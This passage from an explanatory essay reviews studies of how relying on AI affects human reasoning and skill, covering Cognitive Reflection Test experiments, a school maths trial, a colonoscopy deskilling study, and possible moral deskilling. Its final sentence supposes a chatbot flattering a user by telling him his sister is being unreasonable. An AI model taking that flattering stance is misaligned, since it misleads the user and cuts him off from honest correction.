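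Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

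People consulted the AI on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without the AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't eliminate the pattern. It was stronger in people who trusted AI more, and in those who enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

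These results fit surrender, but they don't prove that people failed to think. Someone who tried to check a wrong answer and found the explanation convincing would have made the same mistake. Relying on the AI could also be sensible. If $p$ is the share of questions it gets right, and the effects stay the same size, people with the AI do better on average whenever

$$25p > 15(1 - p)$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 37.5 per cent. Many assistants would easily beat this on questions of this kind. Their users would get more answers right, although they might understand fewer of them.

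### What happens when people stop using AI

Shaw and Nave measured how people performed with an AI available, but to find out whether people lose a skill, researchers have to take the AI away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a trial, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers, did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

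Failing to learn something, as the pupils with the ordinary chatbot did, is different from losing a skill. The best evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

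This result is worrying because the doctors had years of practice and seem to have got worse within months. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the decline. We also don't know whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking is at an early stage. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research survey, also says the effects of long-term use on people's thinking are still poorly understood.

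There is even less evidence about moral judgement. Researchers can't mark Nadia's decision about whether her father should live with her the way they can mark a maths exam or count the patients in whom doctors find an adenoma. But they could test the abilities that Hills associates with moral understanding. They could give some people an AI assistant for moral questions for a year and withhold it from others. Both groups would then decide new cases without AI, explain their verdicts in their own words and say how those verdicts would change if the facts were different. Judges who didn't know who had used the assistant could rate the explanations.

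Until someone runs such a trial, the findings from maths and medicine support the idea of moral deskilling only by analogy. Moral skill may be harder to lose, because people who behave badly often hear about it from those they hurt, whereas a doctor seldom learns that she missed a growth. But this feedback protects people only if they listen. A man whose sister says he was unfair to her might learn from it, unless he first asks a chatbot and it tells him she is being unreasonable.
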